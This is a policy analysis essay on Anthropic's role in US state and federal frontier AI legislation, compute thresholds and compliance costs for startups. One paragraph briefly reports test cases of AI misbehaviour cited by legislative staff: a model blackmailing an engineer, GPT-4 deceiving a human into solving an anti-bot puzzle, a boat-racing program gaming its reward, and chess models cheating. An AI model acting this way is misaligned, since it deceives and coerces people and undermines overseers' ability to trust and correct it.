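After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency requirements, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had introduced SB 53 early that year, and he rewrote it to match the group's report, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Two of the groups behind SB 1047, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project.

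By mid-July the state Senate had passed an early version of the bill 37 to 0, and an Assembly committee had approved the bill 12 to 0. Anthropic's endorsement on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, came far too late to have started it. The bill probably would have passed the legislature without the endorsement, since the same legislature had passed a much tougher one the year before over the industry's objections.

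However, Anthropic had been involved before it endorsed the bill. Clark said the company was proud to have worked with Wiener "to help bring industry to the table" and develop the safeguards, KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported. In his October statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The drafting history is consistent with this. The bill had no revenue threshold in early July, committee staff suggested $100 million, and the final law set it at $500 million. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic did influence the final law, but at least one of its changes exempted smaller companies.

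Anthropic's warnings also reached the legislators. In their July analysis, committee staff retold the story of the boat-racing program, naming Amodei, and described the test in which Claude blackmailed an engineer as "an even more troubling case". This is probably the best evidence for Sacks's claim that Anthropic's warnings lead to laws. But the staff also cited a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight so that a human would solve an anti-bot puzzle for it, a study of chess-playing models that cheated, and an international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio. They would have had plenty of material without Anthropic. They also told legislators that the strange behaviour had appeared in research settings and that experts disagreed about how much danger it pointed to.

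Meta and OpenAI were among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, according to Government Technology, and OpenAI warned Newsom in a letter that its requirements would be duplicative and burdensome. After he signed it, Meta called the law "a positive step", and OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path towards "harmonization with the federal government". KQED overstated their support when it took such remarks to mean that other developers "got behind Wiener's effort". Lima-Strong notes that neither company openly championed the bill and that trade groups representing some of the large developers asked Newsom to veto it.

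Anthropic was unusual in helping SB 53 before it passed, but it shared its main argument with Senator Scott Wiener's office, which also promoted the bill as a way to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and "establish a level playing field".

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act came from two Democratic legislators, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed it in June 2025, about three months before Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote on X in June that the company had not taken a position on the bill, but he criticised it as too broad and said it could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Clark's criticism at the time the bill passed makes it hard to hold Anthropic principally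 responsible for it.

In Illinois, OpenAI was the company that attracted attention. The state's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires yearly outside audits from 2028. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* reports that OpenAI had opposed similar bills elsewhere but endorsed this one as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 makes it responsible for that law, then by the same standard OpenAI is responsible for SB 315, whatever Anthropic did behind the scenes in Illinois.

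Anthropic might still have had an indirect effect on these states, because they could copy California's law. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that legislators had scrutinized frontier models more closely after the first bills on them became law. But the effect has been small so far, since only a handful of states introduced similar bills in 2026 and only Illinois had passed one by July.

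### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

Sacks's claim is strongest when it is about federal law. Anthropic could be responsible for state laws it didn't write if it blocked the one measure that would have stopped them all. The House passed that measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, in May 2025 as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill. Senators then softened the proposal, so that states would lose access to some federal broadband money if they kept regulating AI. The House version would have made SB 53 unenforceable, and the Senate version would have made it expensive for California to keep. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, and Amodei criticized it in the *New York Times*.

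But Anthropic was one opponent among many. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress against the moratorium, and so did 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about how it would affect children and her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She briefly accepted a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

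That vote was probably closer than the final count suggests. Going by the count alone, Anthropic would have had to change the minds of about half the Senate for its lobbying to have decided the result. But senators often join the winning side once they can see how a vote will go, and the real contest was over a few Republicans in the days before. Anthropic could in theory have influenced some of them, but Blackburn's reasons had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and governors had their own interest in keeping their powers.

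Amodei replied that the moratorium offered no federal alternative, which is a good answer to the suggestion that Anthropic wants 50 different sets of rules. It doesn't answer the causal argument, because a company that opposes a ban still helps preserve state laws, even if its reasons are good.

A more serious problem for the causal argument is that helping to defeat a moratorium on state AI laws is different from causing states to pass them. States enacted 99 AI laws in 2024, before anyone in Congress had proposed the moratorium. If Anthropic had defeated it alone, the company would bear some responsibility for the laws' survival, but legislators would still have had their own reasons for writing them.

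### The preemption fight since then

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans in Congress made another attempt in November 2025 to block states from enforcing their AI laws. That attempt also failed. On 4 December Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties in Washington. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described the meetings as an attempt to repair relations with the White House. A week later Trump signed his order against state AI laws, so any attempt by Amodei to talk officials out of it failed.

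The order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel those laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this point about each of the administration's moves. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

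Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions. In May 2026, before a court had decided the matter, the governor signed a weaker replacement. Elsewhere, the order seems to have changed which laws states passed more than how many. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, down from 39 a year earlier, and that legislators had shifted towards child safety and data centres, two subjects that the order left to the states. He is cautious about the cause, since the states that passed nothing did not look obviously different from the others. Still, the total number of laws fell only slightly under direct presidential pressure, which suggests that legislators have strong reasons of their own to regulate AI.

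Congress has meanwhile moved towards combining limits on state AI laws with federal safety rules, which the moratorium lacked. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

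Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill would leave states free to protect children and to regulate businesses that use AI, so most of the state regulation that Sacks called a frenzy would survive. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal law does.

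Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz have discussed a stronger bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

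None of this had become law by early December 2026. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which makes another plain moratorium unlikely. But Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation.

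### Whether the laws would have passed without Anthropic

To support his claim that Anthropic is "principally responsible", Sacks would need to show that most of these laws would not exist without the company and that it did more than anyone else to produce them. He offered no evidence of either in his post.

Sacks's claim would be much stronger for California if he widened it to include the network of safety groups and donors he had attacked in the spring, because AI safety advocacy groups sponsored both of Wiener's bills there. But those groups don't simply follow Anthropic. In 2024 they backed a version of SB 1047 that the company refused to support. Even the whole network could not plausibly account for the deepfake, health and chatbot laws that make up so much of the wave.

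Anthropic is most likely to have made a difference when SB 53 reached Newsom's desk. He had vetoed Wiener's previous bill after a fierce industry campaign, and in 2025 OpenAI and several trade groups were again complaining. This time Anthropic, a leading developer based in San Francisco, told him that it could accept the rules and wanted them, which must have made signing easier. But Newsom had commissioned the report that the bill followed, and he would have looked foolish if he had rejected his own experts' advice. Unless someone from his office says that he was undecided until Anthropic spoke up, he would most likely have signed SB 53 anyway, perhaps with a lower revenue threshold.

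## Whether the laws Anthropic supports burden startups

SB 53's more expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so nearly every startup is exempt from them. The law is therefore a poor example of what Sacks claimed in 2025, that state laws were damaging the startup ecosystem. He found a better example in October 2026, when a draft federal bill written by Anthropic leaked. Its computation threshold was one-tenth of California's.

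### What each rule requires, and of whom

Amodei's claim that SB 53 exempts every company below the revenue threshold was slightly wrong, because smaller frontier developers still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a transparency report must give the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A company would put most of this on its product page anyway, so Amodei's error makes little practical difference to startups.

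The revenue test also counts the revenue of affiliates. *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A startup therefore loses the exemption if a giant company buys it, but not if it only has ordinary minority investors.

Anthropic had suggested a revenue test before SB 53 contained one. In July 2025 it proposed a transparency standard for the largest developers, with example cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. This was presumably the "early version" of the exemption for which Amodei later took credit. Anthropic can fairly claim some credit for the idea, but California set its revenue cut-off five times higher than the one in Anthropic's example.

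New York and Illinois largely followed California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the first federal draft from Obernolte and Trahan closely resembled all three states' laws, including their definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The New York details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit requirement comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

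| Rule | Training computation | Size test for the main duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
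| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Similar to California, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | No figure | About $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending, as examples | Publish a safety framework and a summary of tests, protect whistleblowers |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research | Publish risk reports every six months, hire outside evaluators, run a security programme, report incidents within 15 days |
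| Leaked federal draft, October 2026 | 10^25 | $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents within days, pay for an outside evaluation every 180 days |

Anthropic's requests became more demanding over those 15 months. In 2025 it mostly wanted companies to disclose information. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) also wanted outside evaluators to examine developers' models, fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and some way for the government to stop an unsafe model. It also proposed a computation threshold one-tenth of the one in SB 53. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had already called that law's threshold of 10^26 an acceptable start that might miss some powerful models, so the change was not entirely abrupt.

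### Who wrote the October draft

Sacks called the draft "Anthropic-written" in a post on 17 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The document does not prove this. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text that does not contain the word "Anthropic" and has no sponsor, bill number or final title. Its findings section is empty. Rijo treated it as an unverified discussion draft.

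Anthropic confirmed Sacks's claim that it wrote the bill. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then wrote on X that the draft was "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" and that Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his post.

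He was also right about the threshold, where the draft departs from Anthropic's framework. The framework covers a developer only if it exceeds 10^25 operations and also meets either the revenue or the research spending test. The draft defines anyone who has trained or started to train a model above 10^25 operations as a "frontier developer", and uses the revenue test only to separate an upper tier from a lower one. A startup with one such model and no revenue would be outside the framework but in the draft's lower tier.

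The harm to that startup depends on what the lower tier has to do. According to Rijo's summary, the safety plans, incident reports and paid outside checks are required of "the biggest AI labs". If the lower tier has only duties like those California gives smaller developers, the direct burden would be light.

### Whether 10^25 would reach most of Silicon Valley

Sacks conceded in his post that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he predicted that, as written, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he said the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that developers use for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

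A standard rule of thumb shows what sort of model reaches 10^25:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To predict each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^13) operations, which is almost exactly 10^25. Such a model would have been impressive in 2024, but it is far from the frontier in late 2026.

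The cost of a training run depends on the chips. Suppose a company rents chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak but averages 40% of that. Training to 10^25 operations would then take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours, and cost about $14 million. Ten thousand chips would finish the run in about a month. A run of 10^26 operations would cost ten times as much.

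If the price of computation then fell by 30% a year, the same runs would soon get much cheaper:

| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| At the assumed price | $14 million | $140 million |
| After 3 years | $4.8 million | $48 million |
| After 5 years | $2.3 million | $23 million |
| After 10 years | $0.4 million | $4 million |

These figures cover only the final training run. Staff, data and failed experiments cost extra, so a company would need well over $14 million to produce a competitive model. But a startup that has raised $100 million could do it today, and a much smaller one could in five years. If computation keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold will apply to smaller and smaller companies, as Sacks assumes.

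The laws Anthropic supports might not burden startups. In an August 2026 podcast, *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), the host Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed how Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. If they are right, the price of renting chips could stay high for years. Few startups would then train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and chip prices would be a much bigger obstacle for them than any safety law.

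The weaker part of Sacks's argument is the inference that, because a startup could afford to train a large model, the laws burden "most of Silicon Valley". Most startups have no reason to train one from scratch. They pay for access to another company's model or adapt an open-weight one.

The way the draft counts operations supports his conclusion better. According to Rijo, a model's total includes any later training, such as fine-tuning. Suppose a startup downloads a 70-billion-parameter model that is already just over the threshold and trains it on another billion tokens of its own data. By the same formula, this adds 4.2 × 10^20 operations, or about 0.004% of the total, and costs less than $600 at the assumed prices. If a court decided that the startup had "trained" the resulting model, that would make it a frontier developer. Adapting open-weight models is common, so on that reading many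 small companies could fall under the law.

Congress could prevent this with one sentence that counts only the operations a company performs itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act take a similar approach. As a rough test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning towards the total, so it has the same ambiguity, but the ambiguity affects far fewer models because the threshold is 10^26 operations.

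Counts of models also support part of what Sacks says. Epoch AI's count of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP was already well out of date by late 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Raising the threshold tenfold would remove only about half of the models, and cheaper computation would bring the number back up within a few years.

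But these are counts of models, and one company may release several a year, so even 306 models would come from far fewer than 306 companies. Silicon Valley has thousands of startups, and by 2028, at least, the draft would not cover most of them unless fine-tuning counts as training. Sacks's prediction is hard to test because he gave no date for "eventually".

### Revenue tests and movable thresholds

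A revenue test resolves most of this objection, because cheaper chips don't push a small company over $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's June framework applies such a test to all its duties. If Congress copied that definition into the October draft, the bill would no longer cover the startups Sacks is worried about. He has said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so he and Anthropic are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

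Revenue alone is a bad measure of danger, though. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful model before it has sold anything. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, an online commentary on the House bill, had made this complaint about an earlier version, and describes how the sponsors responded with three tiers:

- Any developer above 10^26 operations has to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
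- "Large" developers, which the commentary defines by $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly independent audit.
- "Very large" developers, with figures of $5 billion and $10 billion, must also hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. About five companies are in this tier.

U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines AI spending broadly, including money for training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however a company records it. This makes the spending test hard to dodge. A company would have to spend an average of more than $300 million a year to reach the middle tier, and most startups spend far less.

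Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for going further and basing frontier regulation mainly on the company, with a trigger such as its total annual spending on AI research or computing. That would solve the fine-tuning problem, because a startup that spends $600 adapting a model isn't a frontier company. It would also cover a big developer whose many medium-sized models all stay below a computation threshold.

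Another solution is to let the computation threshold rise. For example, legislators could set it at a tenth of the largest training run, which would put it at around 10^26 today. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that only 14 to 16 new models a year would meet a test of this kind through 2028, a stable number because the threshold rises as the largest training run grows.

But if a model trained with 10^25 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after other developers have trained models with 10^28. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. Anthropic notes in its framework that dangerous models may therefore need less computation in future, and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on what models can do. So although raising the computation threshold over time would be fairer to startups, safety may be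 a reason to lower it. Under the framework, a government agency would decide, reviewing the criteria at least once a year. That is sensible, but a startup planning a training run could not be sure which rules would apply when the run finished.

### What compliance would cost

Sacks argues that big laboratories can absorb the costs of safety rules more easily than small firms can. The remarks EconoTimes reported include no estimate of those costs. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so nobody can have measured their full effects, and companies have had less than a year's experience with California's. For now, any estimate of the burden must rest mostly on what the laws require companies to do.

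The burden of the lighter duties is probably small. Suppose a startup needs a lawyer and an engineer for two months each year to write its transparency report and prepare for incidents, at a total cost of $100,000. If it has just spent $14 million on a training run, these duties add less than 1% to that cost. The burden would still be small if the $100,000 estimate were several times too low.

However, the paperwork would not get cheaper as fast as the computation. If the training run cost $400,000 in ten years, the same $100,000 of paperwork would add a quarter to the bill. Sacks's argument therefore gets stronger with time, and if Congress passed a law with a fixed threshold now, it could become a nuisance to small developers even if it hardly affected them at first.

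The heavier duties in Anthropic's June framework would cost far more. A company would need people to test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, write reports twice a year, protect its models from theft and work with outside evaluators. If that took 30 specialists at $500,000 each and $5 million in evaluators' fees, it would cost $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, compared with 0.03% for Anthropic at its August 2026 run rate of $65 billion.

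So medium-sized developers are at a real disadvantage, of the kind Sacks describes. But a company with half a billion dollars in annual revenue is a startup only in a loose sense. Even without a law, it would have to do much of this work to sell to banks or the military, which have their own security requirements. The strongest complaint would come from a company with little revenue that spends just over $1 billion a year on AI research, since the framework covers it in full. But such a company could presumably find another $20 million for safety.

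Some critics think the October draft would make compliance too cheap. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves without meeting any standards. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Sacks thinks the draft covers too many companies and Hashim thinks it demands too little of the ones it covers, and both could be right. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic had told its safety critics it would revise parts of the text. If Anthropic tightens the rules for evaluators without also narrowing the definition of a frontier developer, Sacks's complaint will have more force.

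### Fifty sets of rules

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist who co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks, makes an argument that doesn't depend on any threshold. He says fifty separate state regimes favour rich firms because they can afford lawyers in every state. A startup that sells software nationally might have to check dozens of laws before it has ten employees.

This is a good argument about state AI laws in general but a poor one about frontier laws. Only three states have full frontier laws, and their requirements are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the three laws share core priorities with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, above all requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. A developer that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, and the Illinois audit could presumably use much of the same evidence.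 Most of the companies subject to all three laws are very large.

Small companies have more to fear from state laws on hiring software, automated decisions and chatbots, which can apply to companies that don't train models. Anthropic had little to do with most of these laws, but its federal draft would give startups little relief from them. Rijo notes that the draft would stop states from making their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and the evaluation of AI developers, while leaving them free to regulate privacy, consumer protection, child safety and the ways companies use AI. Startups would therefore still face most of the state laws that affect them, while Anthropic would avoid most of those that affect its own models.

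There are decent reasons to divide the law this way. Catastrophic risks cross state lines, and states have a long history of protecting consumers. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar division. Cimino has said that Anthropic will revise the preemption language so that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators. Still, the draft would replace separate state frontier rules with a single set, which undermines the idea that Anthropic wants fifty sets of rules to exhaust its competitors.

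### Startups as customers and as rivals

Amodei answered the charge in his 2025 statement by pointing to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic works with "tens of thousands of startups", he wrote, and with hundreds of accelerators and venture capital firms. He concluded that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

This is convincing for startups that build products on Claude, because Anthropic loses revenue if they fail. The cost of compliance would also barely raise their bills. If Anthropic passed the whole assumed $20 million a year on to its customers in proportion to their spending, a startup that pays $1 million a year for Claude would pay about $300 more.

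Suspension of a model is a bigger risk for startups. Under the October draft, a federal court could suspend a dangerous model for an initial 45 days, and a startup whose product ran only on that model might have nothing to sell during that time. The draft takes some account of this, since Hashim notes that the court would have to consider the harm to users before issuing an order. Startups already face the same risk, as they found when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026.

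Amodei's answer is much weaker for startups that train their own models, because they compete with Anthropic. A company can sincerely want thousands of startups to flourish as its customers and still prefer to have few rivals. Sacks has argued that small, specialised models put pressure on companies like Anthropic because they are cheaper and faster but still useful. If a law made such models harder to build, some startups would buy access to Claude instead.

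EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic limits the use of Fable 5 for frontier AI development. This may be a reasonable precaution, given the company's fears about self-improving AI. But it means Anthropic already treats startups that use Claude to sell accounting software differently from those that want to use it to build something like Claude.

The October draft is the best evidence so far of how Anthropic would treat the second group in law, but it is mixed. Its 10^25 threshold covers some small developers that Anthropic's own framework leaves out. However, its revenue test suggests that Anthropic did not give those developers the heaviest duties, whereas someone trying to cripple them presumably would have. The draft's findings section is empty and some of the penalties are blank, so the threshold is at least as likely to be a drafting mistake as a plan.

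### Whether the laws favour Anthropic over other large companies

Critics could drop the claim about startups and argue instead that Anthropic wants the law to require its existing practices, so that its biggest rivals have to adopt them.

There is some evidence that the rules Anthropic supports would burden its rivals. Anthropic's June framework would require developers to publish a safety framework, a "system card" describing each major new model, and a risk report every six months. Anthropic already publishes system cards, and it committed to regular risk reports in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A rival would have to create any of these documents it lacked, probably in a format close to Anthropic's.

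Anthropic's biggest rivals already had most of the policies that a transparency law would require. When Amodei argued for a federal transparency standard in June 2025, he said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published such policies and gave outside researchers early access to their systems, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He meant to show that the standard would be easy to meet, but his remark also means that Anthropic could expect only a small advantage over those two companies from a law requiring such policies. The law would have hurt companies with weaker safety practices more, which Anthropic would say was its purpose.

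OpenAI's behaviour since then is hard to reconcile with the charge. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that in June 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. OpenAI had complained about SB 53 less than a year earlier. It may have changed its mind because it now has to comply with the state laws anyway and would rather deal with one national version. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI is Anthropic's closest competitor and would be unlikely to ask for these rules nationwide if they gave Anthropic an important advantage. Both companies could still gain at the expense of medium-sized developers.

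Between June and October, Anthropic softened its position on independent evaluation and the threat of having a model blocked, the measures that would cost large companies most. In the framework, it had suggested licensing evaluators, paying them from a common fund, and sometimes assigning them to companies at random, so that developers could not shop around for a lenient one. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and companies could pay them directly as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. If so, Anthropic was protecting OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as itself, since they could all have chosen their own evaluators too.

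## Licensing, open-weight models and agreements to slow down

Under SB 53, a company can sell any model as long as it publishes the required documents, follows its own safety framework and reports incidents. In 2026, Sacks increasingly argued about other rules, which could keep a competitor off the market altogether. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it sells a product. Restrictions on open-weight models could take away the cheap models that many startups build on. An agreement to slow down is a deal between competitors to limit how fast they improve their products.

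Licensing can exclude rivals through delay as well as cost. If a regulator took three months to approve each new model, a startup that spends $5 million a month would use up $15 million while it waited, possibly with nothing to sell, but a large company could keep selling its previous model. A regulator with wide discretion could also demand tests that only the biggest companies know how to run.

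### The August 2026 exchange

The argument about licensing grew out of a rumour that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". The investor Gavin Baker described it on *All-In* in August 2026, saying he had heard it from several people he trusted. Kahn reported that Baker thought the remark revealed a plan for Anthropic and the US government to decide who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called the remark "hubristic". Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it.

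Baker later thanked another user on X for "setting the record straight", but added that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard versions of the story and found it consistent with Amodei's public messages. That is evidence of Anthropic's reputation, but very little evidence of what Amodei said. Even if the quotation were accurate, predicting that one company will outgrow all the others is different from planning to use regulation to make that happen.

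In his reply to Baker, Amodei rejected the idea that AI must either be concentrated in a few hands through regulation or be distributed widely. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because the best models need so much computing, and that fair institutions can counteract this. He compared these institutions to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

To support his claim that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller competitors, he cited the testing process that the company had recommended to the White House and to CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. The process would test frontier models more strictly than models behind the frontier. This would help a challenger while it was catching up, but the challenger would lose this advantage just as it became a serious threat to Anthropic.

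Baker had also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei answered that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises, such as curing cancer. Two months earlier, he had written that people worry about AI because they correctly see that its risks are real. Both explanations could be true, but neither he nor Baker offered evidence about what had changed people's minds.

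Sacks responded that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would face long queues for approval, which would hold America back while China carried on without such delays. Kahn replied that some Chinese AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-made content, are already stricter than American ones. This only partly answers Sacks, because labelling rules don't delay a model much. A better example is China's requirement, since 2023, that many public chatbots pass a security assessment before launch. Chinese AI companies have still done well.

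### Whether Anthropic has proposed a licence

Amodei did call for something like an approval process in June 2026. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure laws were no longer enough and that the government should model its regulation of AI on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance.

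An aircraft maker needs the FAA's certificate before an airline can fly a new design. But the framework that Anthropic published with the essay doesn't require a company to wait for a certificate. It gives several options for stopping unsafe models, and in the most detailed one, a government agency could act only if it found one of these violations:

- The company had not completed or published its reports or outside evaluation.
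- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from deploying more frontier models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on sale. Anthropic also suggested ways legislators could limit the agency's power, such as making it go to court for every penalty, forbidding it to act on its own opinion of the risk, and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike.

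This is closer to a recall power than a licence. The federal bill Anthropic drafted later in the year is similar, since it relies on regular outside evaluations and lets courts suspend a dangerous model. "DMV for AI" therefore exaggerates what Anthropic has written down. But in his August post Amodei also supported government testing before release. If companies could not launch without that testing and the government had too few testers, they would face the queue Sacks described.

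Amodei's support for a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gives Sacks a better argument. Hassabis has proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The brokers pay for FINRA, and a firm generally can't sell securities to the public without joining. An AI version could let the leading companies help write the tests that newcomers have to pass, though that would depend on who ran it. Amodei said only that he supported the idea.

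By then, the Trump administration was also moving towards testing models before release. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in June that the administration's proposed vetting system had left some in the industry wishing for Biden-style regulation. According to King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly discussed the FINRA model with industry, and a Senate bill would require frontier developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models. Officials with little reason to favour Anthropic were considering at least as much control as it had asked for. That makes the idea harder to explain as one company's commercial scheme, though it doesn't show that the idea is a good one.

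### Restaurants, cars, aircraft and medicines

Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, while Kahn preferred restaurants and cars. Governments regulate these in very different ways:

| Product | What the US government requires | Likely effect on new companies |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant food | A permit and regular inspections | Small, because the requirements are fairly cheap |
| Cars | Makers certify their own compliance, and the government can order recalls | Moderate, though factories cost far more than compliance |
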